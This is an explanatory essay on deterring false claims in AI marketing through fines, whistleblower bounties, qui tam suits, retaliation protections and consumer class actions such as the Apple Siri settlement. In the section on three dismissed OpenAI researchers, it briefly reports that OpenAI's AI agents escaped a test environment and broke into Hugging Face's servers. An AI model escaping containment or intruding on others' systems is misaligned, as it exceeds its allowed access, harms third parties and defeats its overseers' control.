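The legal scholar Richard Craswell looked for ways around this problem in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999). One is to apply a constant multiplier, based on the average p, to a whole class of cases. This punishes easily detected violations too heavily and hidden ones too lightly, but courts need only one estimate and companies know the penalty in advance. Craswell also stressed that a company's behavior depends on how much its expected penalty falls when it behaves better, so a fine smaller than H / p can produce the right change.

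Suppose testing a claim before publishing it costs a company $200,000 and cuts the chance of a sanction from 10% to 2%. A fine of $2.5 million is enough to justify the test, because cutting the chance by 8 percentage points lowers the expected fine by $200,000. If an untested false claim does $3 million of harm, dividing that harm by the 10% chance of a sanction gives a fine of $30 million, twelve times as much. The smaller fine works because testing makes a sanction less likely. It would do little to stop a founder who already knows the claim is false and so has nothing to learn from a test.

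US law has long used constant multipliers. Antitrust law and the civil part of the federal racketeering statute give successful plaintiffs treble damages, or three times their loss. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, also trebles damages. Three times the harm is the right total when p is one third. One third is also the best estimate of the share of corporate fraud that comes to light, but p is that high only if every detected case ends in a sanction. If p is 5%, a company facing treble damages expects to pay only 15% of the harm it causes.

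The United Kingdom instead ties its maximum fine to the size of the company. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court. The maximum is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Tesla's 2024 revenue of about $98 billion, the maximum would be about $9.8 billion, some 40 times the Benavides judgment. The CMA first used its new powers in November 2025, when it opened investigations into eight companies, including the ticket sellers StubHub and viagogo. The investigations concerned sales practices such as hidden fees and misleading time-limited offers, not claims about AI.

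A turnover-based fine can grow with the company, but a low p still limits its deterrent effect. If p is 5%, a maximum fine of 10% of turnover has an expected cost of 0.5% of turnover, so it can deter only lies that bring in less than that. A start-up with £1 million in sales faces a fine of at most £300,000, with an expected cost of £15,000. If it can use a false claim to raise several million pounds from investors, the fine is a minor expense. Basing the maximum on money raised as well as turnover would suit such companies better, although many would have spent the money before they were fined.

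### Penalties that silence honest companies

Raising penalties also affects companies that are trying to tell the truth. In its brief, the Chamber warns that the verdict against Tesla will act as an "innovation tax". It argues that Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance, since the plaintiffs did not claim that every car needed the missing safeguards. But Tesla had alternatives to leaving the feature out. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to the roads it was designed for. A company worried about its advertising can also describe the product more accurately without removing anything from it.

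Over-deterrence is a more serious concern when a company does not know whether its claim is true. Kenneth Corts (2014) modeled this situation in *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*, where a company can pay to learn more about its product before advertising it. If the penalty is extremely high, the company either pays for the research or says nothing. When research is expensive and the claim is probably true, silence deprives buyers of useful information, so the best penalty is finite.

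For example, two companies might each stand to earn $1 million from publishing a claim, with a 5% chance of a sanction if the claim is false. The first knows its claim is false, so any fine above $20 million deters it. The second cannot afford to test its claim but is 90% sure it is true. Its chance of a sanction is therefore 0.5%, and it will publish unless the fine exceeds $200 million. A fine between $20 million and $200 million would deter the first company without stopping the second from publishing.

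This range depends on courts punishing only claims that turn out to be false. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, the second company also breaks the law, because it had no adequate evidence when it spoke. If the agency punished both companies equally often, no fine could deter one without also deterring the other. Deterring both is acceptable for a safety claim, where a 10% chance of being wrong is too high. For a claim that software saves an hour a week, buyers might prefer to hear an honest estimate, especially one that states how uncertain it is.

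*False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2018) argues that the best policy can be to tolerate some false advertising. In its model, buyers know that some claims of high quality are false, so they trust all such claims less. False claims harm the buyers they mislead, but the distrust they create also forces sellers with market power to charge less for products they claim are good. Under some conditions, the benefit of lower prices outweighs the harm from deception.

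That result does not apply well to most false AI claims. It holds only if buyers have a realistic idea of how often companies lie, and none of the students in the computer mouse experiment suspected a false AI label. Lower prices also don't help people outside the sale, such as Benavides and Angulo, who got nothing from any discount a sceptical Tesla buyer might have demanded. The model is a better argument for tolerating inflated claims about a writing assistant than about a car.

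### Certainty and severity

Becker's model treats the certainty and severity of punishment as interchangeable for a risk-neutral offender, but research on crime suggests they are not interchangeable for real offenders. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening already long prison sentences has little effect, while policing that makes arrest seem more likely can reduce crime considerably.

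There are good reasons not to apply this directly to companies. Much of the evidence on severity concerns extra years at the end of a long sentence, which an impulsive young offender may barely consider. A company can ask its lawyers to estimate a fine, and may have to pay all of it in a single year. Severity could therefore matter more to companies than to such offenders.

But an executive who makes a false claim may sell their shares or leave the company before any fine is imposed, and delay makes a penalty a weaker deterrent even for a company that plans ahead. Tesla was still appealing the verdict more than seven years after the crash in Key Largo. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a penalty seven years away counts for about half its face value.

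Evidence from industrial pollution suggests that what other companies learn from a penalty can matter more than its size. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution at US pulp and paper mills reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine, including mills that had not been fined themselves. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. For false AI claims, this favors regular, well-publicized fines of moderate size over one very large verdict and counts against settlements that require no payment.

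Those regulators already had frequent reports on what each mill discharged, so a fine mainly changed mills' beliefs about whether regulators would pursue violations. AI companies file no comparable reports on the accuracy of their advertising. A fine against one vendor may convince others that the FTC is serious about enforcement without convincing them that it will detect their own false claims.

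### Why companies comply when fines are low

If expected penalties were all that mattered, far more companies would break the law. The economist Winston Harrington pointed out in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) that US regulators rarely inspected most polluters and seldom fined the violators they found, yet companies seemed to comply most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox.

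Harrington's explanation was that regulators rarely inspect companies in good standing and treat them leniently, but move a company caught breaking the rules into a group that they watch closely and punish heavily. Suppose compliance costs $100,000 a year, the chance of being caught is 5%, and a first violation carries no fine. If joining the watched group would cost the company $3 million over the following years, the expected cost of a violation is $150,000, so compliance is cheaper.

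The FTC's orders work somewhat like this, but with less leverage. An AI company can often easily comply with its order by dropping the claim, so the prospect of an order is a weak threat. A founder who expects to sell the company within a year may not care about the order's reporting duties at all.

Other explanations rely less on the regulator. Managers may overestimate the chance of a sanction, worry about their reputation, or think they should obey the law. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle questioned whether the paradox exists. They found that minor violations in Norway were common and rarely punished, while serious ones were less common and carried a credible threat of heavy sanctions. Companies responded to penalties much as Becker would predict, and compliance looked high only to observers who did not separate minor violations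 from serious ones.

False AI claims may follow the Norwegian pattern, in which exaggeration is widespread and outright invention is less common. An honest company may need no penalty at all, so p matters most for companies willing to lie. Those companies also have the most reason to hide the evidence, and outsiders can often get it only from an employee.

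## The SEC whistleblower program and bounties for insiders

Employees exposed 17% of the 216 alleged frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), while auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing important responsibilities. An engineer who knows that an AI product doesn't work as advertised therefore has a good reason to keep quiet, and a bounty is one way to outweigh it.

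### How the SEC's program works

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower bounty in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. To qualify, a person must volunteer original information before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject. That information must lead to a successful case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

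Within that range, the award depends mainly on how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if the maximum award would probably not exceed $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing that counts against them, such as taking part in the fraud. Every AI settlement the SEC has reached so far is below about $16.7 million, the point at which 30% reaches $5 million, so the presumption would cover all of them if they were large enough to pay an award.

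The whistleblower doesn't have to be an employee. Original information can come from a person's own knowledge or from independent analysis, so a researcher who tests a listed company's AI product and finds it far less accurate than advertised might qualify. The contractors who placed orders by hand for the shopping app Nate could also have reported what they were doing.

A whistleblower can stay anonymous by submitting the tip through a lawyer, but must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays an award. The Dodd-Frank Act also lets whistleblowers sue employers that retaliate against them and recover double their lost pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this protection to people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager that an accuracy figure is invented has no retaliation claim under the Act. The earlier Sarbanes-Oxley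 Act does protect internal reports, but mainly at listed companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the ruling was one reason tips to the SEC rose to a record that year.

### Tips and awards by year

The SEC's awards have varied widely from year to year. The table's totals for fiscal 2023 to 2025 come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and those for fiscal 2026 come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

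| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People who received awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By early August it had awarded about $88 million, nearly 90% of it to three people, and it awarded roughly $70 million more before the fiscal year ended in September. Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency less generous than it used to be.

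Awards are unlikely to return to the 2023 level soon. In fiscal 2026 the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in penalties, disgorgement and interest. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case, the SEC had collected every dollar, and each award had been the full 30%, awards would have totaled only about $329 million.

The number of tips is a poor guide to how many insiders come forward. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, up from about 24,980 the year before, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. But two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips and more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. Excluding theirs, the number of tips rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

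Even with those tips excluded, the SEC paid about one person for every 300 tips it received in fiscal 2025. This ratio is only a rough guide to the chance of an award, because most awards are for tips from earlier years, but it suggests that a potential whistleblower should not count on being paid. That year the SEC also denied awards to 275 people, often because they had not given the information to the agency themselves or because its staff had never used it.

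### Why most AI cases pay nothing

The largest of the SEC's four AI settlements, Delphia's $225,000, was far below the $1 million threshold for an award. An insider who had given the SEC complete proof in any of those cases would have received no award from that settlement. Even without the threshold, the maximum award of 30% in the Delphia case would have been $67,500, less than many engineers earn in a year.

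Suppose an engineer at the vendor that falsely claims to resolve 90% of queries expects to lose $500,000 in pay by reporting it. The engineer has copies of the logs and estimates a 25% chance that the case will succeed. If the award is 30% of what the SEC collects, the SEC would have to collect about $6.7 million for the expected award to cover the lost pay ($500,000 ÷ 0.25 ÷ 0.30). The vendor could pay that from its $20 million in assets, but the SEC has settled its AI cases for far less.

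A large sanction doesn't reward a whistleblower if the SEC cannot collect it. In fiscal 2025, one whistleblower helped the SEC's staff understand complicated transactions, identify witnesses and prepare subpoenas, but received nothing because the agency had collected no money by the time of its final order. An insider at Nate would face the same risk, because any award would depend on what the SEC could recover from the founder.

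The FTC has brought more AI cases than the SEC but pays no comparable bounty. An employee who had shown the FTC that Workado's accuracy figure was false would have received nothing. Copying the SEC's program would not help much in cases like these, since Workado paid no money and 30% of Air AI's $50,000 payment would be only $15,000.

A bounty for AI cases would probably need a lower threshold and a guaranteed minimum. The SEC already pays awards from a fund of money collected from offenders, so a minimum award would not have to come from the company the whistleblower reported. The fund held about $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025. Paying $250,000 to one whistleblower in each of the four AI settlements would have cost $1 million, about 0.3% of that balance. But a guaranteed payment would also encourage people to report trivial cases, and the SEC would have to spend time on them.

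### AI sold to the government

Insiders have a better chance of a reward when the customer is the federal government. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits false claims for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim, such as an invoice. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a vendor can't protect itself by avoiding tests.

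An insider can file the suit on the government's behalf, which is called a *qui tam* action. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days, and often much longer, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. If the department takes over, the insider usually receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the insider can continue alone and receive 25% to 30%. The Act can therefore make both detection and pursuit more likely, whereas an SEC whistleblower depends on the agency to act. Insiders filed 979 of these suits in fiscal 2024.

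Suppose the vendor sells its customer service system to a federal agency and sends 24 monthly invoices. If the false 90% claim costs the agency $1.5 million, treble damages are $4.5 million and penalties add at least $336,000. If the Justice Department takes over the case, the engineer's share would be roughly $725,000 to $1.2 million. The engineer would receive nothing from an SEC settlement of $225,000.

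Cybersecurity cases show how the Act could apply to claims about AI safety. In July 2025, the DNA-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses and misrepresented how secure they were. The government did not need to allege that hackers had exploited the weaknesses. A former Illumina manager had filed the suit and received $1.9 million. An AI vendor that falsely told an agency it had tested a model for dangerous behavior could face a similar suit even if no one had been hurt.

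The insider must still prove that the false statement mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence the violation was not material. An agency that depends on a mediocre AI system might keep paying for it even after learning that the vendor's claims were false. The *qui tam* process also faces a constitutional challenge. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida held that it unconstitutionally gives private people the powers of government officers, although appeals courts had upheld it for decades.

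The federal Act does not cover sales to private customers. Many states have their own versions, and California's also covers spending by local bodies such as school districts, including the Los Angeles district that bought AllHere's assistant. A vendor that sells only to businesses or consumers faces little risk under any of these laws.

### Do bounties expose more fraud?

Health care provides some of the best evidence that money affects whether employees speak up. The government pays for much US health care, so insiders can often sue under the False Claims Act and receive a share of any money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health care employees may also see clearer evidence of fraud, since billing records can show that a hospital charged for a treatment it never gave. But the gap is large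 enough that money is probably part of the explanation.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, addresses this problem with a natural experiment. Federal appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, and some of their rulings made it easier or harder for whistleblowers to be paid. Each ruling applied only in that court's region, so the researchers could compare the change in whistleblowing there with the change in regions where the law had stayed the same.

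Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated the suits for longer, joined a larger share of them, and settled a larger share. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak or invented complaints, those shares should have fallen.

Whistleblowers may also make cases more successful after an agency opens them. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call and colleagues combined government records of whistleblower complaints with US enforcement actions over false financial statements. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies paid roughly $90 million more in penalties, their employees paid over $50 million more, and executives received prison sentences about two years longer.

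These comparisons control for company size and other differences between cases, but they cannot show that the whistleblowers caused the outcomes. Employees may be more willing to come forward when the fraud is large and the evidence is already strong, and those cases would end in heavier penalties anyway. Most of the cases also predate the SEC's bounty, so they provide better evidence for the value of inside information than for the value of paying for it.

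If insiders do shorten cases, they could greatly help enforcement against false AI claims. An insider who handed over internal logs at the start could have prevented much of the delay in the Evolv and Nate cases.

### Do bounties deter it?

To show deterrence, a study needs evidence that companies commit less fraud, not only that the authorities catch more of it. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) tried to do this in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* This was difficult because the Dodd-Frank bounty applied to every listed company at once, leaving no obvious comparison group.

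Before Dodd-Frank created the federal program in 2010, some states had false claims acts broad enough to let whistleblowers sue over losses to state pension funds. Companies whose shares those funds owned already faced the threat of a bounty, so the federal program changed less for them. Berger and Lee compared these companies with those for which the threat was new. After Dodd-Frank, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others.

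If about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, as the Andersen study estimated, a fall of that size would leave between 7.8% and 8.8% doing so. That is a worthwhile reduction for a program that funds its awards with money from offenders, but most of the fraud would remain. Pension funds choose which shares to buy, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways that affected fraud after the financial crisis.

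Bounties probably deter false AI claims less than they deter accounting fraud. Accounting fraud at a large listed company can lead to sanctions of tens of millions of dollars, so the company runs a serious risk that an employee will be tempted by the bounty. A start-up founder who expects a small or uncollectible fine has much less reason to worry that someone will report them for a bounty.

### How large should a reward be?

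*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) weighs the benefit of large rewards against the risk of false reports. A reward has to compensate the whistleblower for harms such as lost income and the hostility of colleagues, and a very large one would persuade almost any insider to report. But a larger reward also makes it more tempting to accuse an innocent employer. If courts sometimes believe false accusations, honest companies face penalties too, so a company gains less by being honest.

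For example, suppose that with a moderate reward, a company that lies about its AI has a 12% chance of being sanctioned and an honest one has a 1% chance. Suppose also that a much larger reward raises these chances to 18% and 9%. With a $20 million fine, lying adds $2.2 million to the company's expected penalty under the moderate reward but only $1.8 million under the larger one. The larger reward therefore deters lying less, even though it makes a lying company more likely to be sanctioned.

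The SEC's rules reduce this risk because a false report earns nothing unless the agency wins a case and collects money. The agency can also permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. The more common problem is probably the staff time needed to sort through thousands of useless tips. Evidence about some AI claims is also relatively hard to fake. An investigator can check an alleged resolution rate against the company's logs, whereas a report that managers "don't take safety seriously" depends more on the whistleblower's word.

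Another objection, from companies, is that bounties encourage employees to skip internal channels and go straight to the government. This could delay a fix, since a compliance officer who learns that a figure is 90% on the website but 50% in the logs can correct the website the same day. The SEC doesn't require whistleblowers to report internally, but it may increase the award of those who do. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency also dates their tip from the internal report, so they don't lose priority to anyone who contacted it in the meantime.

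*Digital Realty* works against these rules by denying Dodd-Frank's protection to anyone who has told only the company, so a careful employee has reason to contact the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time. Congress could remove this conflict by protecting internal reports too, which would probably do more to encourage them than a slightly larger award.

Percentage awards can also make waiting profitable. Suppose an engineer discovers a false claim when the likely recovery is $5 million, so a 30% award would be $1.5 million. If the company goes on raising money for a year and the recovery grows to $15 million, a 30% award would be $4.5 million. The SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025. But it cannot give a qualifying whistleblower less than 10%, so even after the largest cut the engineer in this example would still receive $1.5 million,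 the same as for reporting immediately.

The risk that a colleague reports first is a better safeguard. If someone else has already given the SEC the same facts, the engineer's information may no longer help the case, and the engineer may receive little or nothing. That risk may be small at a start-up where only two or three people can see the logs.

### The complaint about OpenAI's non-disclosure terms

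A bounty cannot work if employees have signed away their right to it. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say* (2024), whistleblowers told the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements made employees waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation. They alleged that the agreements also required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

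SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In September 2023 it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over such agreements. The rule also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that the SEC fined $225,000 the same month for making departing employees waive their right to whistleblower awards.

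The rule is easier to enforce than a ban on false claims because the forbidden terms are in a contract that hundreds of people may have signed, and one employee's copy is enough to prove the case. An honest company loses almost nothing by removing these terms, so strict enforcement would carry little risk of over-deterrence.

However, Rule 21F-17 covers only communications with the SEC about securities law. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them are not yet regulated. A false statement to investors about a safety test is already illegal, so an employee who reports one has far more protection than an employee who thinks a true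 but incomplete statement hides a serious danger.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The question of what safety researchers can tell outsiders came up again in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three employees who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety.

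Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals would discourage others from openly disagreeing about safety.

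OpenAI disputes this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found clear violations of its policies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not publicly specified what information each of them mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. AI companies have secrets worth protecting, and an employee who cares about safety can still break a reasonable rule about handling them.

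Neither account describes a dispute about a false claim to customers or investors, so an SEC award would probably not have been available. Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation for reporting to the SEC, so it would not have covered conversations with METR either. A confidential tip to the SEC would have been legally safer, but METR has the technical knowledge to judge whether an AI company's account of a safety incident is accurate.

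Three researchers lost their jobs after a dispute over outside communications. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they will probably make reporting a false safety claim seem personally riskier to other employees. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

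### Protection without a bounty

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would bar companies from retaliating against employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover reports to managers as well as to regulators and Congress, which would close the gap left by *Digital Realty* for AI workers. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a researcher who talks to an outside evaluator such as METR.

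Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide within 180 days, sue in federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not use a contract to make workers give up these rights. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, already protects some employees who report serious risks.

The bill could lead to more reports even without paying a bounty, because making it less risky to speak up encourages reporting, as a higher reward does. In *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied increases in unemployment benefits in US states, which make losing a job less costly. They found that employees filed more complaints about workplace safety after the increases, though no one had offered them a reward.

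Protection and bounties also work better together. If the bill cut the engineer's expected loss from $500,000 to $250,000, the SEC would have to collect about $3.3 million for an award to cover that loss, down from about $6.7 million. In a case too small for an award, the engineer would still expect to lose $250,000 by reporting. A retaliation lawsuit can take years, and winning it doesn't guarantee that another AI company will hire someone known for reporting a previous employer.

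## The Apple Siri settlement and the right of buyers and rivals to sue

When buyers can see for themselves that a claim is false, they can sue without an insider's documents or an agency's attention. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action by iPhone buyers who said it had advertised a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that did not yet exist. That is more than 100 times what the FTC's seven AI settlements brought in together.

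### From the announcement to the settlement

Apple presented the new Siri at its developer conference on June 10, 2024, as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers. Apple said the assistant would draw on a user's personal information, understand what was on the screen and act across apps. Apple promoted it again when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, including in a video starring the actor Bella Ramsey.

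In March 2025, Apple delayed the features and pulled the advertisements, which had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action*. Peter Landsheft sued on March 19, and seven related cases followed. The new Siri arrived with iOS 27 in the fall of 2026.

In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own watchdog, published its findings on an Apple web page that had "Available Now" at the top of a list of features. Apple released those features in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. The watchdog found that the claim was unsupported when Apple first made it and that the footnotes were too inconspicuous to correct it (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). Apple disagreed but said it would follow the recommendations. The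 watchdog did not review the claims about the new Siri, because Apple had already withdrawn them, but the buyers' complaint cites the finding as if it covered them.

In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, the buyers' lawyers, Clarkson, Danitz and King (2026), describe a combined complaint from July 2025 that named 69 buyers and relied on the consumer laws of nearly every state. Apple asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it had said from the outset that features would arrive over time and had already delivered about two dozen of them. The two sides agreed on a settlement in principle that December, before the judge had ruled, so no court has decided whether the advertisements were unlawful. Apple admitted no wrongdoing.

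Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026. Five of the named plaintiffs had objected that some buyers' claims were worth much more than others', but she found that the Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Buyers have until December 21, 2026, to file claims, and the final approval hearing is on February 24, 2027 (Lake, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, 2026). Apple's shareholders are pursuing a separate suit over the same delay.

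### Less than $7 a phone

The $250 million settlement covers 37,078,131 phones, which about 36 million people bought. It comes to $6.74 per phone, or 0.6% of the average price of about $1,110. Yet the settlement provides claimants with $25 per phone, which is possible only because most buyers will not file a claim. The payment can fall if many people claim or rise to as much as $95 if few do.

The lawyers plan to ask for up to $70 million in fees, and administration and other costs should take about another $6 million. That leaves roughly $174 million, which the table divides by the number of claims, assuming the court approves the full fee.

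| Share of phones claimed | Number of claims | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5 million | $95 (the cap) |
| 4.9% | 1.8 million | $95 |
| 7.7% | 2.8 million | $61 |
| 9% | 3.3 million | $52 |
| 19% | 7 million | $25 |
| 100% | 37.1 million | $4.69 |

In November, the lawyers said early claims suggested payments of at least $61, according to Lake. That implies buyers will claim for fewer than one phone in twelve.

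Low claim rates are normal in consumer class actions. In *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), FTC staff studied 149 of them and found a median claim rate of 9%. The average was 4% when settlements that notified more people counted for more. Clarkson and colleagues list four earlier settlements over phones and other devices, with claim rates of 18% in a case about defective Google phones and between 2.57% and 3.6% in three cases against Apple.

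A low claim rate leaves most buyers unpaid but need not weaken deterrence. Under this settlement, Apple gets none of the $250 million back, however few people claim. If it had promised only to pay $25 to each claimant, it would have paid about $37 million plus fees at a 4% claim rate. A court that wants to deter companies from making false claims should therefore care more about whether unclaimed money returns to the company than about the promised payment.

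### Did the advertising still pay?

The buyers' experts estimated the harm with a conjoint survey, in which people choose between products with different features and prices, and researchers infer from their choices what each feature is worth. The experts found that an "AI Enhanced Siri" added 5.5% to the market price of an iPhone, or $61.06 at the average price. Across all the phones, that comes to $2.26 billion, about nine times the settlement.

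The figure is an upper estimate from one side of a lawsuit, and it assumes the new Siri never arrives. Apple argued that delivering the features would eliminate the damages. Its position had some legal support, since a California court had refused to certify a class in a case against Hewlett-Packard after a software update gave buyers what they had paid for. But a phone lasts only a few years, so two years without a feature is still a loss. If someone keeps a phone for four years and the new Siri is missing for the first two, a reasonable estimate of the loss is half the premium, or about $31. On that basis, the total harm is $1.13 billion, and the settlement covers 22% of it.

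Apple kept the iPhone 16's starting prices at the previous year's level, so any benefit from the Siri advertisements probably came mostly from selling more phones. If its gross margin on each phone was 37%, about what it earned on all its products in fiscal 2024, it made roughly $410 per phone. The $250 million settlement equals the gross profit on about 610,000 phones, or 1.6% of those covered by the settlement. If the advertisements produced more than 1.6% of sales, they were profitable even after the settlement, leaving aside legal costs and any harm to Apple's reputation.

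There is some evidence that the advertisements helped. The complaint cites a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective buyers were more interested in an upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature. In January 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors that the iPhone 16 had done better in markets where Apple Intelligence was available. But that difference may have had other causes, because those markets did not include China, where Apple faced strong local competitors, and Apple Intelligence also included features that worked. Some of the people the advertisements persuaded would have bought a new iPhone a year later anyway. An effect of 1.6% is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

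A public regulator may yet penalize Apple more heavily, relative to sales, than the US settlement did. In November 2026, officials at South Korea's Fair Trade Commission recommended fining Apple up to 67 billion won, or about $50 million, over similar iPhone 16 advertisements (Lee, 2026, *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads*). The maximum fine is 2% of the related sales, more than three times the US settlement's share. Apple can still respond before the commission decides.

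### What the law lets buyers do

US buyers cannot sue under the FTC Act because only the FTC can enforce its ban on deceptive practices, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973). But every state has its own consumer protection law, and nearly all of them let buyers sue. The buyers in the Siri case sued mainly under California's statutes on unfair competition, false advertising and consumer remedies. Unlike most securities fraud rules, these statutes do not require buyers to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

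Buyers who sue lack one of the FTC's main advantages. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a California appeals court held that private plaintiffs must prove an advertisement false, and that only public officials can require the advertiser to produce its evidence. A vendor that has never tested its product has broken the FTC's substantiation rule, but a buyer who sues has to do the testing to prove the vendor's claim false.

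That can be expensive. Pieces, the Texas company whose software summarized patients' records, advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a hospital would need to check about 30,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding even one severe error. A single error would not disprove the claim, so the hospital would have to check many more to show it was false.

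### Why the Siri claim was unusually easy to challenge

Apple's buyers did not need such a test, because anyone with the phone could see that the features were missing. Apple then announced the delay itself, and Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) calls the dispute a case about timing. The advertisements were public, Apple had records of how many phones it had sold, and it could afford to pay.

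Even so, the lawyers reviewed more than 14,000 documents, commissioned the survey and spent over 12,700 hours on the case. At their usual rates that time was worth $11.9 million, and a $70 million fee would be about six times that. The fee works like a bounty that draws lawyers toward companies like Apple, because the same 28% share of a $1 million settlement would be $280,000, far too little to cover this much work.

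Suppose the vendor that falsely claims to resolve 90% of queries has 400 business customers, each of which loses $20,000, for the same $8 million total as in the original example. Each customer knows only its own results, and hiring an expert to examine the system could easily cost more than $20,000. If 5% of the customers sued anyway and all of them won, the vendor would pay $400,000 and keep most of its $5 million gain.

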